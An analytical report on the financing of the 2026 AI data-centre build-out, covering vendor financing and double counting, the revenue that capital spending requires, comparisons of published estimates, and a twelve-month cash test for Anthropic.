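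The Fed's November report covered seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Barr expects the debt on their balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Their other obligations could exceed $3 trillion. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), guarantees and contract commitments made up more than $2 trillion of these obligations in the second quarter, and leases that had not yet begun nearly $1 trillion.

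The $3 trillion adds up future payments without discounting them, so it is not comparable with debt. A lease of $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, although at 6% interest it is worth about $97 billion today. The total also counts the guarantees as if all of them had to be paid in full. The Fed said these arrangements could let the largest firms absorb losses that would otherwise hit the rest of the financial system, but could also make the firms' exposure much larger than their balance sheets show.

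The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, related vehicles and utilities. Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because the debt behind the boom was still limited. He worried more about hedge funds that have borrowed heavily to buy AI shares and might all have to sell at once. The July losses at Aschenbrenner's fund are a small example.

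The Bank of England also grew more concerned during the year. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to raise money. In November the Bank said the borrowing might be large enough to add to upward pressure on real interest rates worldwide, and that some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that AI-related companies now issue more debt in a year than most governments borrow, including Britain's. Governments are also borrowing heavily, and central banks are reducing their bond holdings, so AI companies have to compete for private lenders who care about the price.

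## Vendor financing, and how to avoid counting a dollar twice

In vendor financing, a supplier invests in its own customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts. This backing can often help a customer raise money even if lenders distrust it. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia alone had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations and made up to $32 billion of further promises to neoclouds, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Much of the money raised this way returns to the supplier as sales, so anyone adding up a scenario's funding can easily count it twice.

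### Five forms of support

| Form | What the supplier does | Cash the customer gets | When the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | buys shares in the customer | the full price | the shares fall in value |
| Loan | lends cash, or lets the customer pay later | the full amount, to be repaid | the customer cannot repay |
| Warrant | gives the customer the right to buy the supplier's own shares cheaply | none until the customer sells the shares | the supplier's other shareholders own less of the company |
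| Lease guarantee | promises to pay the rent if the customer can't | none | the customer defaults and no new tenant covers the rent |
| Promise to buy unused capacity | agrees to rent chips that the customer cannot rent to anyone else | none unless chips stand idle | demand is weak |

The supplier's risk depends on the terms of the deal. In 2025 Nvidia guaranteed a partner's lease, which could cost Nvidia $860 million over five years. But the partner put about $470 million into an escrow account, and Nvidia could use or sublet the building if the partner defaulted, according to ServerNews' *Помимо циклических сделок NVIDIA теперь раздаёт партнёрам и «кредиты доверия»*. Nvidia could therefore lose at most about $390 million if it can claim the whole account.

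Promises to buy unused capacity help neoclouds because lenders usually want a long-term customer in place before they finance a data centre. If a site could earn $1 billion a year and Nvidia agrees to pay for 30% of it, lenders can count on $300 million a year. In return, Nvidia takes a share of what the neocloud earns above that amount. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

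### The ledger

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's products.

| $ billion | Chipmaker's cash | Lab's cash | What the companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys shares | −10 | +10 | investment of 10 |
| Lab buys chips | +10 | −10 | revenue of 10 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | new outside money: 0 |

The reports of the chipmaker's investment and its revenue are both accurate, but adding them gives $20 billion for $10 billion of chips, and including the lab's own spending gives $30 billion. A table that compares spending with sources of money should list the chip purchase as spending and the chipmaker's investment as a source, and leave out the chipmaker's revenue.

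The chipmaker has effectively sold chips for shares. At Nvidia's margins, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so the chipmaker could repeat the trade for years without running out of cash. But its shareholders might object to owning more and more of the lab instead of receiving cash. During a shortage the trade costs more, because another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips.

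The amount of new outside money shows how far the purchase depends on the supplier:

| Who pays for the chips ($ billion) | Reported revenue | New outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker invests 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chipmaker invests 10, other investors add 20 | 30 | 20 |
| A bank lends 10 and the chipmaker guarantees the loan | 10 | 10 |

The bank's loan is new money even though the chipmaker guarantees it. The guarantee makes the loan possible but provides no additional money, so a list of funding sources should include the loan but not the guarantee.

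### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in ten instalments of $10 billion while OpenAI built up to 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. The companies signed only a letter of intent, which never became a contract. Early in 2026 they replaced it with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares that does not oblige OpenAI to buy Nvidia's chips, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна* (2026). Counting the original $100 billion as a source of funds would have overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

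In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio owned by SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The two sides had discussed $250 billion, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that Nvidia cut this to under $120 billion. The final guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers 20-year leases for 4.25 gigawatts. Under the terms quoted by Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, it takes effect in phases as buildings become ready for use, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins early in 2028. The amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

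Nvidia therefore owes nothing yet under this guarantee, which covers the site but not the chips. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of equipment there, and OpenAI or its lenders still have to provide that money.

### AMD's warrants

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this type of chip, offered OpenAI its own shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and received warrants to buy 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a cent each. Kumar values the warrants at more than $26 billion. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set levels, so it can't sell them all today.

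The warrants work like a rebate, except that the money would come from stock-market investors who bought OpenAI's AMD shares. If OpenAI earned all the warrants at that value, it would get back about $4.3 billion per gigawatt, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate of what a gigawatt's servers and network cost. This would be new outside money, but it is available only if AMD's share price holds up.

### Broadcom and Google behind Anthropic

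The special-purpose vehicle that rents chips to Anthropic arranged a $35 billion private-credit deal in June 2026 to buy about one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make. 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, gives the layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
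| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | – | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom pays the A1 and A2 investors whatever the sale does not cover. Suppose $30 billion of those notes were outstanding and the chips sold for $18 billion. Broadcom would pay $12 billion, and the B investors and the owners would get nothing.

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% comes to $660 million a year on the A2 notes. This figure overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the B investors also charge for being repaid last. Broadcom bears a cost too. Its bonds had the highest median spread, 123 basis points, among five large chipmakers that Reuters examined.

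Google supports the buildings by guaranteeing leases at ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, several of them run by former crypto-mining companies. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* reports that Google would owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted but records a liability of only $815 million. A scenario test should count the construction loans as money for the build-out, not the $44 billion or the $815 million.

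### Nvidia and CoreWeave

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, starting with an order worth $6.3 billion. The order equals about 13% of CoreWeave's debt and averages less than $1 billion a year over the term. It would help CoreWeave through a weak quarter but could not rescue it from a long slump. The high yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds suggest that lenders agree.

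### Cloud companies that invest in their tenants

There are more transactions to track when the supplier is a cloud company, because it also reports capex. Suppose the cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $10 billion on a lab's shares, and the lab uses the share money to rent the data centre. The capex pays for the building and chips, and the rent repays the cloud company for them. Adding labs' computing bills to cloud companies' capex therefore counts the same equipment twice.

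Such deals also inflate the cloud company's free cash flow. The lab's rent raises operating cash flow, but the share purchase is not capex, so free cash flow includes the rent without subtracting the investment that helped fund it. A test of what Amazon or Google can afford should subtract their investments in labs as well as their capex.

Circular money is still only a small part of the largest contract. Google's investment in Anthropic would cover a fifth of the minimum that Anthropic must pay Google through 2033. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors. Nvidia's investments in labs, nearly $50 billion, equal about 12% of the roughly $424 billion in sales it expects for the fiscal year ending in January 2027, and it made some of those investments before that year.

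### Is the supplier a good judge of the risk?

The best argument for vendor financing is that the supplier knows the market better than a bank does. Nvidia sees orders from nearly every cloud company and lab, and if one customer fails, Nvidia knows who else wants the chips. Kress argued in August that labs are growing faster than their credit records allow, and that Nvidia's risk is limited because it can redeploy its equipment. A supplier that guarantees a lease also shares the loss if it misjudges demand.

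A supplier can profit from a loan that a bank would be right to refuse. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $10 billion for chips, and there is a 30% chance that it defaults and the lender loses 60% of the loan. The expected loss is $1.8 billion. A bank earning a few hundred million dollars a year in interest might well refuse, but a chipmaker with a gross profit of $7.5 billion on the sale would gladly guarantee the loan. The guarantee is therefore poor evidence that the lab is financially sound. This argument is weaker while chips are scarce, because the chipmaker could earn the same profit from a safer buyer.

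The other danger is that one company's failure could spread to others. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would lose value, its lease guarantees could fall due, and it would lose sales to one of its largest customers. OpenAI's unused chips would also push down rental prices, which would hurt neoclouds and force Nvidia to rent more of their idle capacity. In a commentary titled *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, the investor Minevich (2026) warns that in such a system "one default travels fast", but he also thinks it would be irresponsible to call the whole system a Ponzi scheme.

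### Lucent and Nortel

Telecom suppliers also financed their customers around 2000. By late that year, the American equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its annual sales. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion. Many of the borrowers were young companies building networks well ahead of their revenue.

One of them was Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to businesses. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of its network. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, which raised Lucent's reported sales. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy. Lucent lost a major customer and much of the money it had lent, and the courts made it return $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months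 before failing.

As carriers failed, equipment vendors lost sales as well as money on bad loans. The surviving carriers cut their orders and could buy used equipment cheaply. Lucent's and Nortel's sales both fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

Nvidia rejects the comparison with Lucent, but size is not a good reason to. Its guarantees and neocloud promises come to about 35% of its expected sales for the year, a larger share than Lucent's. Its promises are also more concentrated than Lucent's, with $105 billion of the $118 billion in guarantees depending on OpenAI.

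The comparison between Nvidia and Lucent fails mainly on cash and demand. Lucent's operations brought in little cash in its peak years, while Nvidia had free cash flow of $43.8 billion in a single quarter. Lucent lent money at the start, but Nvidia pays nothing on most of its promises unless a customer fails. Carriers left much of the fibre they laid around 2000 unused for years, whereas demand for Nvidia's older chips remains strong. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing rentals of Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, a figure that comes from Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer. If the chip shortage ended, however, chips would lose their value much faster than fibre did.

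### Nvidia's retreat

Nvidia began to pull back before Jensen Huang resigned in November. In August it paused some new revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds, weeks after launching the programme, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Slips After-Hours On Report Nvidia Hit Pause*. Nvidia said the programme was still in place. In October Huang told neoclouds that they would need upfront payments from their customers to get chips, according to attendees who spoke to the Journal (republished by Hindustan Times as *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*).

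Kress, now interim chief executive, announced the change on 17 November, saying that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees and that weaker customers would have to show firm demand for their capacity (Bloomberg, in NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*). Nvidia's promises to neoclouds take effect only if the neocloud finds its own financing and gets the chips running. If a project is late, Nvidia can reduce or drop its promise.

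Nvidia has only partly pulled back from vendor financing. Its promises to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the quarter, and Kress described the conditions as a clarification of existing contracts. Nvidia will still help customers with land, power and buildings, and neocloud shares rose after the call. UBS analyst Tim Arcuri estimated that a pullback could remove $50 billion or more from the market. Fifty billion dollars is about 5% of Goldman Sachs's estimate of worldwide AI spending in 2026, but the loss would fall mostly on neoclouds and young labs that have few other backers.

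Nvidia had hoped outside lenders would take over the financing. In August six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, said they would help raise more than $500 billion for its customers. They signed only statements of intent, and no money had flowed by mid-November, according to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*. Huang had wanted to guarantee up to 25% of a project's cost, but investors now want more. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of the Anthropic deal. Guarantees of $125 billion could support $500 billion of projects at 25%, but only about $147 billion at 85%.

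## How much revenue the spending needs

Loans and guarantees let companies build before they have customers, but the money to repay the debt must eventually come from customers. For every $1 trillion companies spend on AI data centres, customers have to pay roughly $400 billion a year if the chips last six years, and over $600 billion a year if they last three.

### From capital cost to yearly revenue

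The owner of a data centre wants the money back, plus a return, before the equipment wears out. The required income works like a mortgage, in which equal yearly payments cover both the loan and the interest. The annuity factor links the purchase price to the payment. It is the value today of receiving $1 at the end of each year for n years, when investors want a yearly return of r:

annuity factor = (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

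To earn a 10% annual return over six years, an owner who pays $4.36 for a piece of equipment has to collect $1 a year from it.

Alphabet's accounts give realistic useful lives for these assets. The company, as quoted by Platformonomics, says that servers and networking equipment make up 65% of its technical investment and generally last six years, while data centres make up the other 35% and last seven to 40 years. The table uses 20 years for data centres and applies Alphabet's 65/35 split to $1 trillion of spending.

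| | Cost | Life | Annuity factor | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $650 billion | 6 years | 4.36 | $149 billion |
| Buildings | $350 billion | 20 years | 8.51 | $41 billion |
| Total | $1 trillion | | | $190 billion |

If the servers last only three years, the annual payment on them rises to $261 billion and the total to about $300 billion. The life of the buildings matters much less, since the annual payment on them would be $72 billion if they lasted seven years and $36 billion if they lasted 40. With six-year servers, raising the return from 10% to 15% increases the total from $190 billion to $228 billion.

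Depreciation is lower than these payments because it doesn't include a return on the investment. Using Alphabet's asset lives, it would be $126 billion a year. Elliott (2026), in *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex*, says AI revenue has finally overtaken depreciation, which he calls a very low bar. An industry whose revenue only matched its depreciation would recover its investment but make no profit, and would have nothing left to pay for electricity.

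At Epoch AI's prices, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of data centres, which use around $16 billion of electricity a year. That brings the yearly cost of the computing to $206 billion. The company that sells AI to customers also has to pay its staff and earn a profit. The share of its revenue left after paying for computing is its gross margin, m:

revenue needed = (server payment + building payment + running costs) ÷ (1 − m)

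At a 50% margin, covering the $206 billion takes about $410 billion of revenue, or about $640 billion with three-year servers. Most published estimates use 50%. That is high here because the $1 trillion already includes the chips that labs use for research, which labs normally pay for out of their gross margin. At a 25% margin, covering the $206 billion would take $275 billion of revenue.

### Why published estimates disagree

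The best-known estimate is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn doubled Nvidia's yearly sales rate to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again to leave the sellers of AI a 50% gross margin. He credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion of AI revenue each, which he thought generous, and still found revenue $500 billion short of the amount needed. His latest update is *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026).

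JPMorgan's November 2025 research, cited in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* (2026), bases its estimate of the revenue needed on a target return. *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, bases its estimate on the share of revenue that cloud companies usually spend on capex. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* reports Bain's 2026 version. JPMorgan's private bank published a new estimate in November 2026, which Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحتاج 3 تريليونات دولار سنوياً… مَن سيدفع؟* summarises. Marin Ivezic, founder of the firm Applied Quantum, made another in October, according to TechRadar's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*.

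| Estimate | Spending it covers | Main assumptions | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, June 2024 | about $300 billion, one year | 50% margin, no return on capital | $600 billion in total |
| Bain, 2025 (Bain) | $500 billion every year | capex is a quarter of revenue | $2 trillion a year |
| JPMorgan, 2025 (J.P. Morgan Asset Management) | over $5 trillion, five years | 10% return | $650 billion a year |
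| Cahn, July 2026 | $750 billion, one year | 50% margin, no return on capital | $1.5 trillion in total |
| Bain, 2026 (ITPro) | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | capex is a quarter of revenue | $6 trillion a year |
| Ivezic, October 2026 (TechRadar) | $1.5 trillion so far, then $1 trillion a year | chips last 5 years, buildings 20 | $2.5 trillion a year |
| JPMorgan Private Bank, November 2026 (Lebanon24) | 129 gigawatts, about $5.2 trillion | 71% of capacity in use, 50% margin | $2.87 trillion a year |

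Cahn's figures are the total that equipment bought in one year must earn over its whole life, not the amount it must earn each year. Spread over six years, his $1.5 trillion is $250 billion a year. The formula gives about $310 billion a year for the same equipment, mainly because it includes a return for investors.

The two JPMorgan estimates differ more than fourfold, although they cover nearly the same investment. The earlier one requires only 13 cents of revenue a year per dollar invested, which yields a 10% return only if everything, including the chips, lasts about 15 years and costs nothing to run. The later one, from the private bank, starts from a building cost of $40 billion per gigawatt. It requires $11 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt to cover operation and capital, or about 28 cents per dollar invested, and then doubles this for the companies that sell AI. The later estimate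 is much closer to the formula and is the better one to compare with a scenario. *What bubble?* (Estrada 2026) reports that JPMorgan has also raised its estimate of AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion.

Bain's ratio describes what established cloud companies have sustained, and does not depend on how long chips last or what return investors want. The formula with a 50% margin gives required revenue of about $1.2 trillion after six years of spending $500 billion a year, well below Bain's $2 trillion. Bain's ratio probably overstates what a fast-growing business needs, because it comes from a mature one.

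Ivezic's rule of thumb is 50 cents of yearly revenue for every dollar invested. The formula gives 46 cents using his equipment lives, a 10% return and a 50% margin. In *The Economics of AI Scale*, bond manager PIMCO instead estimates revenue from capacity. It calculates that $200 billion of servers could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in $1.2 trillion a year at $20 a month each. That is what full data centres might earn at today's subscription price. By the formula, though, those users would need to pay only about $2 a month each to repay the servers and their buildings.

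### Who would have to pay

JPMorgan Private Bank thinks customers could provide $3.57 trillion a year by the early 2030s, $700 billion more than its threshold. Lebanon24 reports that $750 billion of this would come from consumers, but the components it gives total only about $600 billion. The 400 million subscribers paying $13 a month would bring in $62 billion a year, and advertising would bring in $540 billion. The margin over the threshold may therefore be closer to $550 billion.

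Businesses would provide about $2.5 trillion, with 63% of the world's knowledge workers using paid AI. The bank's workforce numbers imply about 230 million users, so employers would pay roughly $11,000 a year for each. Large firms now spend $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Few employers would pay several times that for a better software tool, so most of the revenue would have to come from money now spent on wages or from products that don't yet exist.

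Estimates of how many jobs this involves differ widely. JPMorgan Private Bank calculates that AI would take over 24 million jobs within five years if half of business spending on it replaced jobs at half their cost. Ivezic's figure is 250 million jobs, or the equivalent in productivity, at $100,000 each. Those jobs cost employers $25 trillion, so he is assuming that AI companies collect a tenth of the value to reach his $2.5 trillion of revenue. If they could charge half, as in JPMorgan's example, the same revenue would require 50 million jobs.

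Bain relies less on wages. To reach $6 trillion by 2031, it counts on up to $1.4 trillion from business productivity and up to $400 billion from consumers. Another $1.3 trillion would come from robots, self-driving vehicles and similar systems. The largest item, at $2.7 trillion or nearly half the total, is the development of new products, such as drugs and materials, that are not yet on sale.

### What the companies' own investment implies

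Wachter and Wachter use how much companies invest to infer what they expect AI to earn. They assume that a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar just covers its cost. With a four-year life and a 15% required return, each dollar of equipment must bring in 40 cents a year: 25 cents to replace worn-out equipment and 15 cents for the return.

They start with the $155 billion that the big four and Oracle spent on capex in 2022. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, of which the 2027 figure, $1,090 billion, is the economists' own estimate. The growth in equipment that this spending supports is:

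(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old equipment still working after a year, and the 1.75 covers buying the new stock once and replacing a quarter of it in each of the next three years. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if it has become 2.7 times as productive. Yearly output of the paper's "AI sector" then rises from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027.

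The $870 billion includes ordinary cloud services and warehouses, so the increase of about $1.5 trillion is the better measure of what companies expect from AI. In this model, the owners of the equipment receive a third of output, or about $490 billion of the increase. The formula gives about $350 billion for the same spending, after subtracting $155 billion a year for ordinary capex and before running costs. The paper's figure is higher mostly because it uses a shorter equipment life and a higher return. With a six-year life, the 2.7 would fall to 2.3.

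According to the paper, these results measure what managers believe. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, or each may be building for a market share that not all of them can win. The required productivity gain is 2.0-fold for Amazon but 6.1-fold for Oracle, so Oracle's plans rest on much more optimistic expectations. The $2.34 trillion only restates how much the companies are spending, so using it as evidence that the revenue will come would be circular.

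The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, using 50% to represent maximum uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Extra growth by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

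Without another jump in AI capability, investment would settle at $441 billion a year, well below what these companies are spending in 2026. Their current spending therefore looks excessive unless AI improves a great deal more.

### What customers paid in 2026

Adding up the AI revenue that companies report overstates what customers pay. If a law firm pays a lab $100 million and the lab pays a cloud company $60 million for computing, the lab and the cloud company together report $160 million, but only $100 million came from outside the AI industry. The same double counting happens when a software company buys access to a lab's model and resells it in its own product.

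TechRadar puts optimistic estimates of current AI revenue at $150 billion to $250 billion a year but does not explain whether they include model makers' payments for compute. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about $50 billion, most of which goes to cloud companies and neoclouds. If the estimates include that bill, subtracting it leaves $100 billion to $200 billion from end customers. According to Lebanon24, revenue at the leading model makers has passed $100 billion a year, which supports the low end of that range. Other companies' AI products would add to that revenue.

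Both sources probably use run rates, which overstate revenue for a year of rapid growth. Anthropic's run rate was about $46 billion in the second quarter, and Cahn cites a rumour that it reached $60 billion in July. If its sales had stopped growing in June, Anthropic would take in about $39 billion for the year. Revenue in 2026 is therefore more likely to fall in the lower half of the range.

The next table compares this with the revenue needed for all AI spending worldwide since 2024, using the earlier spending estimates and assuming a 10% return and a 50% margin.

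| Equipment bought in | World AI spending | Revenue needed per year, six-year servers | Revenue needed per year, three-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | $440–645 billion | $180–270 billion | $280–410 billion |
| 2024–2026 | $1.1–1.6 trillion | $450–680 billion | $690 billion–1.05 trillion |

Even if servers last six years, customers are paying about 15% to 45% of the revenue that the equipment bought so far would need. Cahn's cumulative revenue requirement since ChatGPT's launch is about $3 trillion. Spread over six years, that is about $500 billion a year, which is within the table's range for equipment bought through 2026.

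### Can late, hidden or extra income close the gap?

Companies pay for a data centre before it has any customers, so revenue in 2026 should repay equipment bought by the end of 2025. If servers last six years, 2026 revenue is between 40% and 100% of the amount needed to do that. Most of the 2026 gap may therefore come from the delay between buying equipment and earning revenue from it. But to keep up with equipment bought in 2026, revenue in 2027 would have to reach $450 billion to $680 billion, nearly four times the midpoint of the 2026 revenue estimate.

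Growth that fast has happened at single companies, and Cahn, long a sceptic, now sees a clearer path to revenue because of AI coding. But according to Lebanon24, 1% of the firms tracked by the payments company Ramp account for 80% of the AI spending it observes, and AI helps with only about 6% of working hours in the United States. The low share of working hours leaves a lot of room for growth, but with spending so concentrated, budget cuts at a few firms would hurt revenue.

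If equipment worth $1 trillion earned nothing in its first year, its owners would need to earn about 23% more from it in each later year, because they would have fewer years to recover a larger sum. Economist Erik Brynjolfsson explains slow returns with a J-shaped curve, in which productivity falls at first, while firms reorganise around a new technology, and then rises. In SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025), he says electricity took about 30 years to produce a boom. Owners of six-year chips can't wait that long, although a second or third generation of owners might profit. The same article forecasts nearly $4 trillion of cumulative AI spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of revenue, with break-even around 2032.

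Companies do not report all their income from AI as AI revenue. Better models can help Meta and Google choose which advertisements to show, and Amazon says customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. This income belongs in the comparison because the spending totals include the chips that produce it. Each dollar of it can also pay for more equipment than a dollar of a lab's revenue. Meta, for example, owns its chips and sells the advertising itself, so no separate AI seller takes a margin. An extra $100 billion a year of advertising income, with few other costs, could repay nearly $500 billion of equipment.

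It is hard to tell how much income AI has added, because advertising and cloud sales were growing before the boom. Meta's operating cash flow grew by about 10% in the year to the third quarter while its capex grew by 80%, so any benefit is still small compared with the spending. Meta also says that Muse, its AI model, is currently very expensive to run and will become profitable only once its revenue lines reach scale. Forecasts for 2031 and after range from Bain's $100 billion to $200 billion for search and advertising to JPMorgan's $540 billion, and some of this would only replace income from traditional search. Hidden income could plausibly close a large part of the gap for Meta and Google, but it does little for neoclouds or Oracle.

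Chips may also keep earning after their owners have written them off. If servers kept earning for two more years after the sixth, at half as much per year, the yearly payment on $650 billion of servers would fall only 10%, from $149 billion to $134 billion, because income seven or eight years away is worth much less than income today.

A fall in rental prices would matter much more. If rents fell 20% a year, the same servers would need to earn $229 billion in their first year to return 10% over six years. Cahn warned about falling prices in 2024, when Nvidia was preparing a chip with 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, which would halve the cost of the same work. He also argued that chip owners can't protect their prices as a railway can, because new competitors keep arriving.

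So far, rents for older chips have been rising, according to CoreWeave, and some customers have renewed at up to twice their original rate. A six-year chip life therefore looks reasonable while chips are scarce, but a scenario that assumes much faster spending on much better chips should use a shorter life, since the new chips would compete with the older ones.

### What the scenarios' spending would need

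The same method gives the amount customers would have to pay if spending matched the scenarios. The table again assumes that servers last six years and that the margin is 50%. It takes spending of $300 billion for 2025 and $4 trillion for 2029 from Aschenbrenner's assumption that spending doubles each year, and measures revenue growth from $150 billion in 2026. World output comes from *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*, a Techstrong.ai article that equates JPMorgan's $650 billion with 0.58% of global GDP.

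| Spending path | Total since 2024 | Revenue needed the next year | Share of present world output | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, through 2027 | $2.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion in 2028 | 0.8% | 2.5-fold |
| Aschenbrenner, through 2028 | $4.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion in 2029 | 1.5% | 2.2-fold |
| Aschenbrenner, through 2030 | $16 trillion | $6.6 trillion in 2031 | 6% | 2.1-fold |

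Revenue would have to more than double every year on each path. Elliott says the spending that companies already plan would also require growth above the recent 100% a year for five years. JPMorgan Private Bank's threshold is lower, at about 80% a year if the industry has until 2031.

The amounts for 2028 and 2029 are smaller than the $3.57 trillion JPMorgan thinks customers could pay a few years later. The $6.6 trillion for 2031 is nearly twice that, and it exceeds Bain's total even when that total includes $2.7 trillion from new products. Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion of spending in 2030 also exceeds any investment in Wachter and Wachter's model. Without construction delays, investment in that model reaches about $5.8 trillion in 2029, and only if AI's productivity has just jumped another 2.7-fold.

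## What the AI labs owe compared with what they earn

OpenAI and Anthropic receive an estimated 86% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. The estimate, cited by Observer, comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Both labs have promised to pay suppliers many times their own yearly revenue, but the contracts run for years, so the totals are a poor guide to whether a lab will soon run out of money.

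A better test covers the next twelve months:

cash needed = contract payments due + other running costs − run-rate revenue

The lab passes if its cash in hand and any new equity easily cover the result. The run rate leaves out any future growth in customer spending, so the test is strict for a growing company.

### Anthropic's next twelve months

Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the contract payments alone.

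Anthropic's costs other than computing have to be estimated. In the third quarter, computing cost 58% of revenue and the operating margin was minus 3%, so all other costs were about 45% of revenue, or $30 billion a year.

| $ billion | Year to September 2027 |
|---|---|
| Contract payments due | 71 |
| Other costs, at the third-quarter rate | 30 |
| Revenue, at the third-quarter rate | 68 |
| Cash needed | 33 |
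| Cash and short-term investments, September | 132 |
| New equity, November (before fees) | 105 |

Anthropic could pay the $33 billion seven times over. It will probably need less, because its revenue is growing and some of its other costs are share awards to staff, which use no cash. It could need more if it rents more computing power than it has already booked.

The following years are harder to fund. Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* reports that over $451 billion falls due by the end of 2030. About $380 billion of that is due in the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. If revenue and other costs never grew, Anthropic would run out of cash in spring 2030. If revenue halved now and other costs stayed the same, it would run out in spring 2029. To cover the payments in those years from revenue, with other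 costs still taking 45% of it, Anthropic would need about $213 billion in revenue a year, three times its present run rate.

Michael Burry, an investor who is sceptical of AI companies, gives a much higher estimate, saying that Anthropic needs revenue growth of at least 11.6% a month through 2027 to meet its commitments. At that rate, revenue would grow fivefold in fifteen months, to a run rate of about $350 billion. The contracts due through 2030 do not seem to require so much so soon, particularly for a company with well over $200 billion in hand.

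Growth has slowed, however. Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters (Grandhi, 2026) but rose by about 46% in the third. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it cut off in August for breaking its rules, so that revenue will not come back. These customers probably included other AI labs that were training their models on Claude's answers (Mint, 2026). Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third.

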